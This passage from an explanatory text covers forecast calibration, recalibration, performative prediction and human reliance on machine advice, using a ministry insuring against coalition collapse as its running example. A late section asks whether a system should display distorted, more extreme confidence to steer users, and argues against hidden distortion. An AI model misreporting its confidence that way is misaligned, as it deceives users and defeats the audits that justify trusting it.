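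When the system in the example gives a coalition a 0.2 probability of falling, a minister who trusts the forecast does not insure. But coalitions with that forecast fell 30% of the time, so going without insurance costs him 30 on average, 5 more than the premium. When the forecast is 0.8, he insures, as he would have at the true frequency of 0.7. Miscalibration costs him money only if his threshold for insuring lies between the stated probability and the true frequency.

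*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) measures miscalibration by the payoff people lose when they trust the forecasts. The measure takes the worst case over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a low value means that users facing such decisions lose little by trusting the forecasts, even if the forecaster does not know their payoffs.

The table shows the ministry's average cost per coalition for three insurance premiums, with the loss fixed at 100.

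| Premium | Base rate only | Forecast at face value | Forecast corrected to 0.3 and 0.7 | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 27.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| 75 | 50 | 52.5 | 50 | 37.5 |

At a premium of 25, the minister would do better to ignore the system and insure every project, even though its Brier score of 0.22 is better than the base rate's 0.25. At 50, the same forecasts save him 10 per coalition. With corrected probabilities, he no longer does worse by using the system at 25 and 75, but he saves nothing either, because the system doesn't separate the coalitions well enough to put the two corrected values on opposite sides of his threshold.

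Miscalibrated forecasts do not always carry this risk. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes a miscalibrated forecaster that serves every decision at least as well as a calibrated one that knows only the base rate. The same is true of any system whose stated probabilities each lie between the base rate and the true frequency, as an underconfident system's do. The overconfident system in the example can lead the minister to a worse choice than the base rate would because its probabilities overshoot the true frequency.

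A forecast with a poor average score can still be valuable to particular users. The Brier skill score is 0 for always forecasting the base rate and 1 for perfect forecasts. Richardson notes that it equals the forecasts' overall value to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The European Centre's forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, had a skill score of only 0.06, but some users with low cost-loss ratios could get around 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. Coups are also rare, and missing one leads to large losses, so a ministry might find a system for forecasting them useful despite a poor average score.

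The model assumes that the user can put numbers on the consequences and cares only about the average expense over many decisions. A minister whose career would end after one uninsured failure has more to lose than the 100, so he would reasonably insure at a lower probability. The model also assumes that protection does not affect whether the event happens. This is true of insurance, but not of everything a ministry might do about a shaky coalition.

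### Correcting the probabilities with past data

Recalibration means replacing each stated probability with the frequency estimated from past outcomes. In the example, the analyst would change 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.7. The minister would then see that 0.3 is above his threshold of 0.25 and insure, which saves him the 5 per case. The reliability term of the Brier score falls to zero and the resolution term stays at 0.04, so the score improves from 0.22 to 0.21.

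Real systems state many different probabilities, with few cases for each, so analysts usually fit a curve. In Platt scaling, a common method, the curve is a straight line in log-odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

where the log-odds of *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and the analyst chooses *a* and *b* to fit past outcomes. With *a* = 0.61 and *b* = 0, the formula makes the two corrections in the example. It would also turn 0.95 into 0.86, although the system has never said 0.95, so that correction depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Isotonic regression assumes less. It requires only that a higher stated probability never receives a lower corrected one, but it generally needs more data.

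Calibration can improve forecasts a lot. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave language models experimental results from published biology and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis would find support. Half of the hypotheses did. Always answering 0.5 would have given a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277, mainly because their probabilities were much too low.

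The researchers then fitted Platt scaling on each half of the cases and applied it to the other half. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved to 0.206 and Claude Opus 5's to 0.200. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reliability term fell from 0.083 to 0.001, while the resolution barely changed, from 0.043 to 0.045. The models' original probabilities already separated likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, but a user who took them at face value would have done worse than one who assigned 50% to every hypothesis.

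The best calibration method varies by task. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested corrections to the confidence that language models stated when they classified conflict events in Nigeria and Cameroon. Temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by a single number without adding a constant, improved the Brier score by less than 0.001. Isotonic regression cut it by an average of 17.2% in Nigeria and 27.7% in Cameroon.

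Recalibration can also go wrong by pulling every probability towards the base rate. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling brought the models' probabilities close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram but removed nearly all of their resolution. An analyst should therefore check both the diagram and the Brier score after a correction.

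### Why a calibrated forecast can be taken at face value

A decision-maker who has only a fully calibrated forecast to go on can't do better than to act as if it were true. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a well-known result. Suppose a fully calibrated system forecasts whether governing coalitions will fall. Of the coalitions to which it gives a 0.3 probability of falling, 30% fall. A minister who knows only that probability can't tell these coalitions apart, so he can't do better than the action that is best when the risk is 30%.

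The result holds for any costs and losses. A ministry with a threshold of 0.25 and an aid agency with a threshold of 0.6 can use the same forecast, and the forecaster need not know what either will do with it. (It describes what users should do with a probability, and people often respond to one differently.)

The restriction "among those that use only the forecast" matters. If the analyst learns from an ambassador that the finance minister is about to resign, and the system was not given this information, she may be able to improve on a perfectly calibrated 0.3 because she can distinguish this coalition from the others that received the same number.

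### When calibration is only partial

Full calibration requires the observed frequency to match at every probability the system states. This is achievable with enough data for a yes-or-no event, but the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, which makes it much harder to forecast, for example, which of eight parties will lead the next government with full calibration. For systems that guarantee something weaker, Kiyani and colleagues propose that a cautious user choose the policy with the best average result in the worst case the guarantee still allows. Under this rule, the user ignores the forecast and takes the safest action if there is no guarantee, and trusts the forecast if it is fully calibrated.

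A weaker guarantee, decision calibration, is enough to justify trust. The user groups the forecasts by the action they would lead to and checks that the average forecast in each group equals the observed frequency. The minister has two groups, forecasts below 0.25 and forecasts above it. If 60 past forecasts below 0.25 had an average of 0.15, about nine of those coalitions should have fallen. The system in the example fails in both groups, since its forecasts averaged 0.2 in the lower group, where the observed frequency was 0.3, and 0.8 in the upper group, where it was 0.7.

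When forecasts pass both checks, the minister who trusts them pays, on average, what he expected to pay. Another policy might cost less, perhaps because the forecasts of 0.1 are too low and those of 0.2 too high. But no other policy can guarantee a lower cost, because the forecasts may be exactly right at every value, and then nothing beats trusting them.

If the vendor has recalibrated only in bands, the cautious policy is to act on the band's average forecast. Suppose forecasts between 0.2 and 0.3 average 0.27, and 27% of those events happen. A minister who receives a forecast of 0.21 should treat it as 0.27 and insure, because nothing guarantees that 0.21 means a lower risk than 0.29 does.

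Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious policy on two public datasets. In one, a small neural network predicted daily bicycle hires and the user chose a staffing level. The only guarantee was that the network's errors were uncorrelated with its forecasts, which follows from the usual way of training such networks. On ordinary test data, trusting the forecasts gave a slightly higher average payoff than the cautious policy, 0.474 against 0.463. When the researchers altered the outcomes to hurt the trusting user as much as the guarantee allowed, the cautious policy gave the higher payoff, 0.412 against 0.393. Results on the other dataset, of house prices, were similar. Across the two datasets, the cautious policy's payoff was 2–4% lower in normal conditions and 5–7% higher in the worst case, so it is the better choice only for a user who considers something close to that worst case fairly likely.

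In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) instead assume that the user making a yes-or-no decision knows roughly how large the calibration error is, but not its direction. In one example, a patient's predicted risk of 0.04 is just too low to justify treatment. If the system underestimates risk, the doctor will regret not treating, but if it overestimates risk, lowering the threshold will lead to needless treatments. Rothblum and Yona choose the threshold that minimizes the largest possible regret.

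### Where past calibration stops being a guarantee

All of these policies rely on past frequencies, and a ministry may have few resolved cases. In the example, 15 of the 50 coalitions with a forecast of 0.2 fell. The 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 19% to 44%, so it includes both the stated 20% and the minister's threshold of 25%. If the system were perfectly calibrated, 15 or more of the 50 would fall about 6% of the time. The analyst's correction from 0.2 to 0.3 is a reasonable best guess, but she can't be confident that the minister should insure. With 150 falls among 500 cases, the interval would be 26% to 34%, and she could be fairly confident.

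Chance also makes good systems look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated system assigns a probability of 0.2 to each of 50 cases and 0.8 to each of another 50, its reliability term will average about 0.003 instead of zero. A difference of about that size between two vendors, on samples this small, is therefore little evidence that one is better calibrated.

A larger sample does not help if it mixes cases that behave differently. Suppose the system gives many coalitions a 0.2 probability of falling, and half of them have a majority in parliament. If 10% of the majority coalitions and 30% of the minority ones fall, the system is calibrated overall. But the minister should insure the projects with minority governments, and if he relied on the 0.2 forecast, he would insure neither kind.

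Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that his AI forecasting system tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other public data. He recalibrated its forecasts using a shared Platt curve with a separate correction for each source, and added a penalty to keep these corrections small. The evidence for a benefit is weak, since recalibration brought no clear overall gain for his main model. However, with only 200 market outcomes, he could easily have missed a modest gain.

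Two weather models can look similarly well calibrated on average but differ in how well they support particular decisions. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, compared a conventional model with a machine-learning model on European temperatures in 2021, and standard checks showed similar calibration. They then simulated farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost, and measured how far each farmer's expected cost was from the actual cost. The machine-learning model did better for crops that die only at very low temperatures, but this advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive crops. For decisions about heat protection, it did better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. The costs were stylised, but the minister could miss similar differences if a vendor can show him only a global average.

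Conditions can also change after the analyst's checks. Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Its reliability term there was between 0.021 and 0.055, about five times as large as when its training had included the third area. They warn that recalibration needs past outcomes that represent the new cases. A ministry that calibrated its system on parliamentary democracies would lack such outcomes for a military government.

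The forecasting system may also change. Earlier work found that language models' forecasts were too close to 50%, and corrected for this by multiplying the log-odds by √3, which turns 0.70 into 0.81. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same correction to a newer set of forecasts, the Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A vendor that replaces the underlying model should refit the correction, and the analyst should ask whether it has.

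### Forecasts that change what they predict

The insurance example assumed that the coalition's fate does not depend on the forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make the predicted outcome less likely. Police may deter crime by patrolling the places where a model predicts it, and doctors predict disease partly to prevent it.

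A warning that works can therefore look like a mistake. Suppose the system gives each of 100 coalitions a 70% chance of falling, and 70 of them would fall without intervention. The minister offers emergency budget support whenever a forecast is above 50%, which halves the risk, so only 35 fall. The warnings have prevented 35 collapses, but the system looks badly overconfident on a reliability diagram.

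Recalibrating on these outcomes would make matters worse. The system would give the next 100 coalitions of this kind a 35% chance of falling, the minister would not step in, and 70 would fall. The next recalibration would return the forecast to 70%, and the cycle would repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if, among other conditions, outcomes respond smoothly and not too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise, it may never settle. The minister's threshold violates the smoothness condition, because lowering the forecast from 51% to 49% doubles the risk.

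The problem is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any widely published economic forecast would invalidate itself. Later scholars showed that a forecast can still come true after people react to it if outcomes change continuously with the forecast. In the minister's case, the risk jumps instead. It is 35% after any forecast above 50% and 70% after any other, so no single number is right.

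Forecasters can still always achieve a kind of calibration when their predictions influence outcomes, but *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), which proves this, also notes that such predictions are not always desirable. A system advising the minister could give three in every seven coalitions a chance of falling just under 50%, and the other four a chance just over 50%. Half of the coalitions would then fall, in line with the forecasts. If the system had instead given every coalition a 70% chance, the minister would have supported them all and only 35% would have fallen.

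For decisions like this one, the analyst should state the forecast with a condition, such as "70% if donors offer no new support", and record whether they offered any. She can then leave the coalitions that received support out of the calibration check. The remaining coalitions are an imperfect test because ministers tend to offer support where they think collapse is most likely. Offering support at random would give a better test, but few ministers would agree to that with a government's survival at stake.

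## How people weigh machine advice, and what changes it

The calculations so far assumed that the minister acts on whatever number he receives. In experiments, people usually treat a machine's number as advice and move their own estimate only part of the way towards it. How far they move it depends a good deal on whether they have seen the machine make mistakes. Researchers have tried several ways of helping people follow good advice and reject bad advice, with mixed results.

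### Weight of advice

Suppose the analyst thinks that the coalition has a 30% chance of falling. She then sees the system's 70% and raises her estimate to 40%. Psychologists measure her response as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If someone first estimates 30%, receives advice of 70%, and revises her estimate to 40%, she has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, so her weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had kept her 30% and 1 if she had adopted the 70%. The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice.

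*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the usual weight on advice from other people at 0.30 to 0.35. That is too low on average, because someone who hears from one randomly chosen person generally does best by averaging the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The right weight for a machine depends on how accurate it is compared with the person. If an analyst's typical error is twice the system's, and their errors are independent with no consistent bias, the most accurate weighted average gives the system a weight of 0.8. A weight of 0.25 still doesn't prove that the analyst has made a mistake, since it may be about right if she has important information that the system lacks.

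### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether people prefer human or machine judgement. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used real students' applications to predict how well each student had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made predictions.

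The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the results, and a third did both. The last group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

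The model was the better bet in every condition of every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a task about airline traffic from US states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better during practice, but this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. The effect, which Dietvorst and colleagues call algorithm aversion, also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

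Participants had expected far too much of the model. In the first study, people who had not seen it perform thought it would come within five percentiles about 47% of the time. The average payout suggests it did so about 18% of the time. People who saw both sets of forecasts reasonably lowered their estimate for the model to 37%, which was closer to the truth. Their costly mistake was to remain so confident in themselves. They thought they would come within five percentiles 32% of the time, when the true figure was about 14%.

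Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. They gave all participants the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of many people's guesses. Each time, participants gave the advice more weight on average when they were told it came from an algorithm.

| What participants estimated | Advice labelled "algorithm" | Advice labelled as other people's |
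|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next chart position of pop songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much someone would like a potential date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

This tendency is called algorithm appreciation. When 119 researchers predicted the result of the dating experiment, they wrongly expected, on average, that people would give the algorithm less weight.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst's participants were also either indifferent or inclined to choose the model if they had not seen it perform, and became averse to it after seeing its errors.

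People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing any results, 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. It may also matter whether people can follow the advice partially, since Dietvorst's participants had to hand over their forecasts completely, while most of Logg's could move their estimates a little towards the advice.

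The subject of a task is a less reliable guide to how people weigh machine advice. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite studies in which consumers avoided algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seemed subjective. Yet people gave the algorithm more weight when choosing a date, which is a highly subjective task.

People can prefer a machine's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm that had drawn on the estimates of 314 people, and told others that it came from one person. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's a weight of 0.24. The best weight was 0.5 for the single person but close to 1 for the algorithm, because a participant's own guess was only one more opinion alongside 314 others. Participants therefore fell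 further short of the best weight when the advice came from the algorithm.

### Automation bias

People can also rely on a machine so heavily that they stop looking at other evidence. Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s called this automation bias, a term now used in EU law. It leads people to follow a wrong output despite evidence against it (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission).

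The analyst makes an error of commission if she sends the minister the 70% forecast even though a cable on her desk reports that the coalition partners settled their dispute that morning. Suppose the ministry also has a system that sends an alert when a government's position worsens. If she stops following the local press because she expects an alert, and the system misses a defection, she makes an error of omission. The evaluator risks the same error if she reads the 30 transcripts the grader flagged and none of the other 970.

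Research can easily miss errors of omission. The experiments on aversion and appreciation showed participants every case and asked for a judgement, so nobody could overlook one. Researchers also can't calculate a weight of advice for an alert that never came. An analyst who argues with every forecast she receives might score low on that measure and still depend on alerts to decide which countries to look at.

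### Why agreement is a poor measure of reliance

A simple way to measure reliance is to count how often people agree with the machine. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 verdicts from an automated grader, of which 80 are correct, and each accepts 80.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
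| Reviewer's mistakes | 8 | 32 |

Reviewers A and B each check 100 verdicts from an automated grader, 80 of which are correct. Reviewer A accepts 95% of the correct verdicts and 20% of the wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 80% of both, so her decisions are unrelated to whether the grader is right. She makes 32 mistakes, but would have made only 20 by accepting everything. Both reviewers agree with the grader 80% of the time, so the agreement rate doesn't show this difference. A study should therefore report reliance separately for cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong.

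The separate rates do not show how to help a reviewer who does badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, 2024) divides the reviewer's loss into loss from relying on the machine too much or too little overall and loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

Suppose the evaluator and the grader disagree about 100 transcripts, and exactly one of them is right about each. The grader is right about 54 of the 60 long transcripts, where the evaluator tends to overlook details, but only 16 of the 40 short ones. Her best policy is to accept the grader's verdict on the long transcripts and keep her own on the short ones, which gives 54 + 24 = 78 correct decisions.

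In fact she sides with the grader 80 times and gets 66 right. If she sided with it equally often but chose the cases as well as possible, she would accept its verdict on all the long transcripts and 20 of the short ones, and would get 54 + 8 + 12 = 74 right. Her shortfall of 12 therefore comes partly from siding with the grader too often (4 decisions) and partly from siding with it in the wrong cases (8 decisions). Telling her to trust the grader less addresses only the 4. To recover the other 8, she needs to learn that the grader is weak on short transcripts.

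Benk and Sokol object to this method as they do to trust calibration. The method assumes known payoffs and a fully rational benchmark, so it works only when the decision problem is already settled, which is largely true for the evaluator.

Their October 2026 criticism also covers how the field measures trust. Researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance, but they measure both in largely the same way, often by counting how many of a system's predictions people follow. They typically change how trustworthy the system is and check whether reliance changes too. If haste leads people to follow a system they distrust, researchers using this method will record that reliance as trust. The remedy is to ask people about trust and observe their behaviour separately.

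### Displaying the machine's confidence

If a system shows how confident it is, people can in principle rely on it when its confidence is high and on their own judgment when it is low. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores helped people match their trust to the system's performance. But the scores alone did not improve decisions, partly because good joint decisions also require people to know things that make up for the machine's errors. In another experiment, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that confidence scores had little effect on trust.

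Nizri and colleagues then tested whether the calibration of the displayed probabilities matters. In one experiment, 150 online workers each saw 20 rain forecasts and said after each one how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 workers played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, saw the system's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay, and could then revise their rating. After each case, participants saw the outcome and rated their trust in the system.

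Some participants saw a neural network's raw probabilities and others saw recalibrated ones. Recalibration made no significant difference to trust, and people's decisions were linked about equally strongly to the system's predictions in both groups.

This is weaker evidence against calibration than it sounds, because the raw probabilities were already fairly good. They differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans, and recalibration cut both gaps to below 1 point. Nobody could reliably notice such a difference over 20 cases. A ministry that acts on hundreds of forecasts could still lose money through miscalibration that its staff can't see.

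Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so the correction displays more extreme probabilities to compensate. Under the paper's formula, a calibrated 80% appears as about 94%, and a calibrated 20% as about 13%.

With calibration and this correction together, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely than with any other version, and all but one of the comparisons were statistically significant. Trust ratings did not change, so a study using only a questionnaire would have missed the effect. The paper's main measure was the correlation between decisions and predictions, which does not show whether people decided better. More spread-out predictions can also raise this correlation, even if people respond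 to each number as they did before.

### Taking the user's own confidence into account

Users can find it hard to combine a calibrated probability with what they already believe. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) explain why in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Suppose a system gives 100 coalitions a 40% chance of falling and another 100 a 60% chance. Before seeing these numbers, an analyst has sorted the coalitions into those she thinks likely to fall and those she thinks unlikely to fall.

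| | System says 40% | System says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst thinks a fall is likely | 35 of 50 fall (70%) | 30 of 50 fall (60%) |
| Analyst thinks a fall is unlikely | 5 of 50 fall (10%) | 30 of 50 fall (60%) |

The system is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 coalitions with a 40% forecast fall, as do 60 of the 100 with a 60% forecast. But when the analyst thinks a fall is likely, the risk is higher after a 40% forecast than after a 60% forecast. If the minister should act on risks above 65%, the analyst ought to recommend action after a 40% forecast and advise against it after a 60% forecast, a rule that hardly anyone would discover from experience.

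Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem disappears if the system's confidence is "aligned" with the user's, meaning that the actual risk is never lower when the system's confidence is higher and the user's is equal or higher. The system and the user can still disagree. With aligned confidence, the best policy always places more trust in predictions with higher confidence, which makes that policy much easier to find.

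One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the system would show 70%, 10% and 60% in place of its two original numbers. Tests on four decision tasks suggest that alignment may lead to better decisions. The ministry would have to record the analyst's opinion before she sees the forecast and collect enough outcomes for each combination. The system's number would then already include her opinion, so she and the system would no longer be two independent sources.

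### Explanations and track records

An explanation can help if it shows the user where the machine has gone wrong. If it shows that a 70% forecast depends on a newspaper report the analyst knows to be false, she can discount that forecast and keep using the others. This works only if wrong forecasts tend to come with visibly worse explanations. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on how well people's trust matched the system's performance. Language models can write a plausible argument for almost any forecast, so analysts should not expect explanations from these models to be much more revealing.

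Information about accuracy has clearer effects, though not always helpful ones. Rechkemmer and Yin found that a system's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust more than the system's confidence in each prediction did. Yu and colleagues reported in 2019 that trust grew over a series of trials if a system was right at least 70% of the time, and fell if it was less accurate.

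In Dietvorst's studies, by contrast, people rejected a model that predicted better than they did. The type of task may explain some of the difference. Users mostly see success from a system that gives yes-or-no answers and is right 80% of the time, but a model that predicts a student's exact percentile is nearly always off by some amount. Nearly every prediction then looks like a failure unless the user compares it with what a person would have predicted.

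Probability forecasts have a similar problem, because even well-calibrated ones often look wrong afterwards. A minister may remember one coalition that survived a 70% forecast of collapse more clearly than several that fell. His analysts could show him the system's average score next to their own on the same questions. Dietvorst's participants saw both records only one case at a time, so their reaction does not rule out that a summary would work better.

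### Answering first and the right to modify

Some organisations ask people to write down their own answer before they see the machine's. This forces them to think about the case and makes it harder to accept a wrong output without noticing. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of interrupting quick acceptance in *To Trust or to Think*. These methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

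Asking people for their own estimate before they see the advice may do harm where they already rely on it too little, since they may be reluctant to abandon a number they have committed to. Participants in most of Logg and colleagues' experiments answered first and then moved less toward the advice than they should have. No comparison group saw the advice straight away, so it is unclear how much answering first contributed. For a ministry, the main benefit of the method may be a record of the analyst's initial estimate.

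One way to reduce people's aversion to algorithms is to let them change the output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when only small changes were allowed. This seems to work by giving people a sense of control, since a user who can correct an obvious error has less reason to reject the whole system.

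Letting staff modify a system's forecasts is useful if they would otherwise ignore the system. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer errors. But staff can also make good forecasts worse, and it would make little sense to let them modify forecasts if they already follow the system closely. One compromise is to limit the size of their changes.

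### Training people to judge their own certainty

Users are better at deciding when to defer to a machine if they know how reliable their own judgement is, but this is difficult to teach. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, from November 2026, notes that successful training programmes usually combine expert instruction with personal feedback, and often need 100 or more practice judgements to measure a person's errors. Just telling people the right answer after each judgement has not improved their calibration.

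The paper's experiment tested whether people can learn from watching an AI system's probabilities. Three hundred novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 images and saw the correct answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw the prediction of a 94% accurate AI system after each. In the final test, they saw neither correct answers nor AI predictions.

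All participants saw predictions from the same system, presented in one of three ways. One group saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. A second group saw probabilities that recalibration had made much more extreme, and a third saw only the labels "blast" and "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error (the reliability term of the Brier score) fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors stayed roughly the same. Novices tend to use probabilities that are too close to 0 or 100%, and the cautious system showed them less extreme ones. The well-calibrated version could not do this, because a system that is nearly always right must give probabilities close to 0 or 100% to be well calibrated.

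Participants became more cautious in general but did not learn which cells were difficult, and they became no better than the other groups at telling blasts from harmless cells. Such training might help the evaluator in the example rely on the grader the right amount overall, but it would not teach her that the grader is weak on short transcripts. The experiment tested people in the same session as the training, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

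### Should a system misstate its confidence?

These results make it tempting to show people a number more extreme than the best estimate, because those who give advice too little weight might then reach the right answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people working with an AI system made more accurate decisions when it appeared more confident than it should have been.

Exaggerating a forecast cannot always make up for the low weight people give it. If the analyst starts at 30% and gives the system a weight of 0.25, it would have to display an impossible 110% to bring her to 50%. A distortion that suits the average user also misleads others. If the system displays 94% when the true risk is 80%, someone who takes the figure at face value and acts only on risks above 90% will act by mistake. Exaggeration helped people decide with the system present, but caution helped them learn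 to judge without it, so no single distortion serves every purpose.

The ethical objection to a hidden distortion is that it takes the decision away from the user. The minister is responsible for what he does, and he can't weigh a risk properly if someone has altered the number to steer him. The distortion also undermines the checks that would justify trusting the system. An auditor who compares displayed probabilities with outcomes will find that events forecast at 94% happen 80% of the time, and an analyst who corrects the forecasts will undo the distortion.

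*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* rejects covert misreporting despite its own results. It proposes that the calibrated probability remain available and that developers disclose any altered version and its purpose. Trainers could easily meet the disclosure condition by telling learners the examples are deliberately cautious. It is harder to see how disclosure would work in a live briefing, because a minister who knows the numbers are exaggerated may discount them again. It is safer to give him the calibrated number and explain which actions it justifies.

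### How far this reaches professional analysts

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for a few dollars, and many learned the outcome within seconds. A professional analyst knows her subject, may wait months for an outcome, and has a reputation to protect.

The closest evidence comes from Logg and colleagues, who asked 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals the same four questions, about a person's weight, Tesla's deliveries, sanctions in response to a cyberattack, and Brexit. The online workers gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave advice little weight whether or not it was labelled that way. Among people who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the online workers.

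Logg and colleagues conclude that resisting the advice made the professionals less accurate. The evidence for that is weak, because only three of the questions were forecasts and the advice on them was poor. It gave a 20% chance to an event that did not happen, and 12% and 54% chances to two that did. Its average Brier score on the modern scale was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The professionals also knew nothing about the algorithm's record, and a careful analyst should give little weight to an unknown source.

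Their reluctance itself fits other findings, though. Experienced lawyers gave less weight to advice than law students did in a 2011 study that Logg and colleagues cite. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people who knew more about the subject relied less on a helpful statistical rule and did worse as a result. Many analysts will probably give a forecasting system too little weight on subjects they know well. It is uncertain whether they will do the same with a language model that argues fluently for its forecast, since participants in the earlier experiments mostly received only a number.

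Simulations can't fill this gap. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) study how displays might affect security analysts who decide which computer alerts to investigate. They report much lower losses from a display that accounts for how serious a missed attack is. But a program stood in for the analysts. It investigated alerts rated more than 70% likely to be attacks to represent people with a misleading display, and alerts rated more than about 9% likely to represent people with the improved one. Because a missed attack counted ten times as much as a false alarm, the lower threshold was very likely to produce lower losses. They propose a study with human participants to test whether real analysts would behave this way.

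A ministry can measure for itself how much weight its analysts give a system's forecasts, by logging each analyst's first estimate, the system's forecast, her final number and the eventual outcome. If the log shows that she moves a tenth of the way from her first estimate to the system's forecast on elections, where the system has been more accurate than she has, she should move further. The same log may show that she is right to ignore the system on coups.

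## When human adjustment improves a machine forecast

A log of first estimates, machine forecasts and final numbers can also show whether an analyst's changes made the forecasts more accurate. Psychologists began comparing expert judgement with formulas long before language models existed, and the formulas were usually more accurate.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information about a case in her head, with mechanical prediction, in which anyone who applies a fixed rule to the same information gets the same answer. He reviewed about 20 studies, on outcomes such as success in training and return to prison. In nearly all of them, the mechanical method did at least as well as the experts.

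William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared expert and mechanical predictions in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts' predictions were substantially better in 6–16%. The experts' experience made little difference.

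One reason is that a formula is consistent, while an expert may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. AI forecasters share this advantage only partly, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so developers average several runs. The older studies also mostly compared experts with formulas, so they provide less evidence about an analyst who sees a machine's 70% forecast and wants to change it.

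### Broken legs

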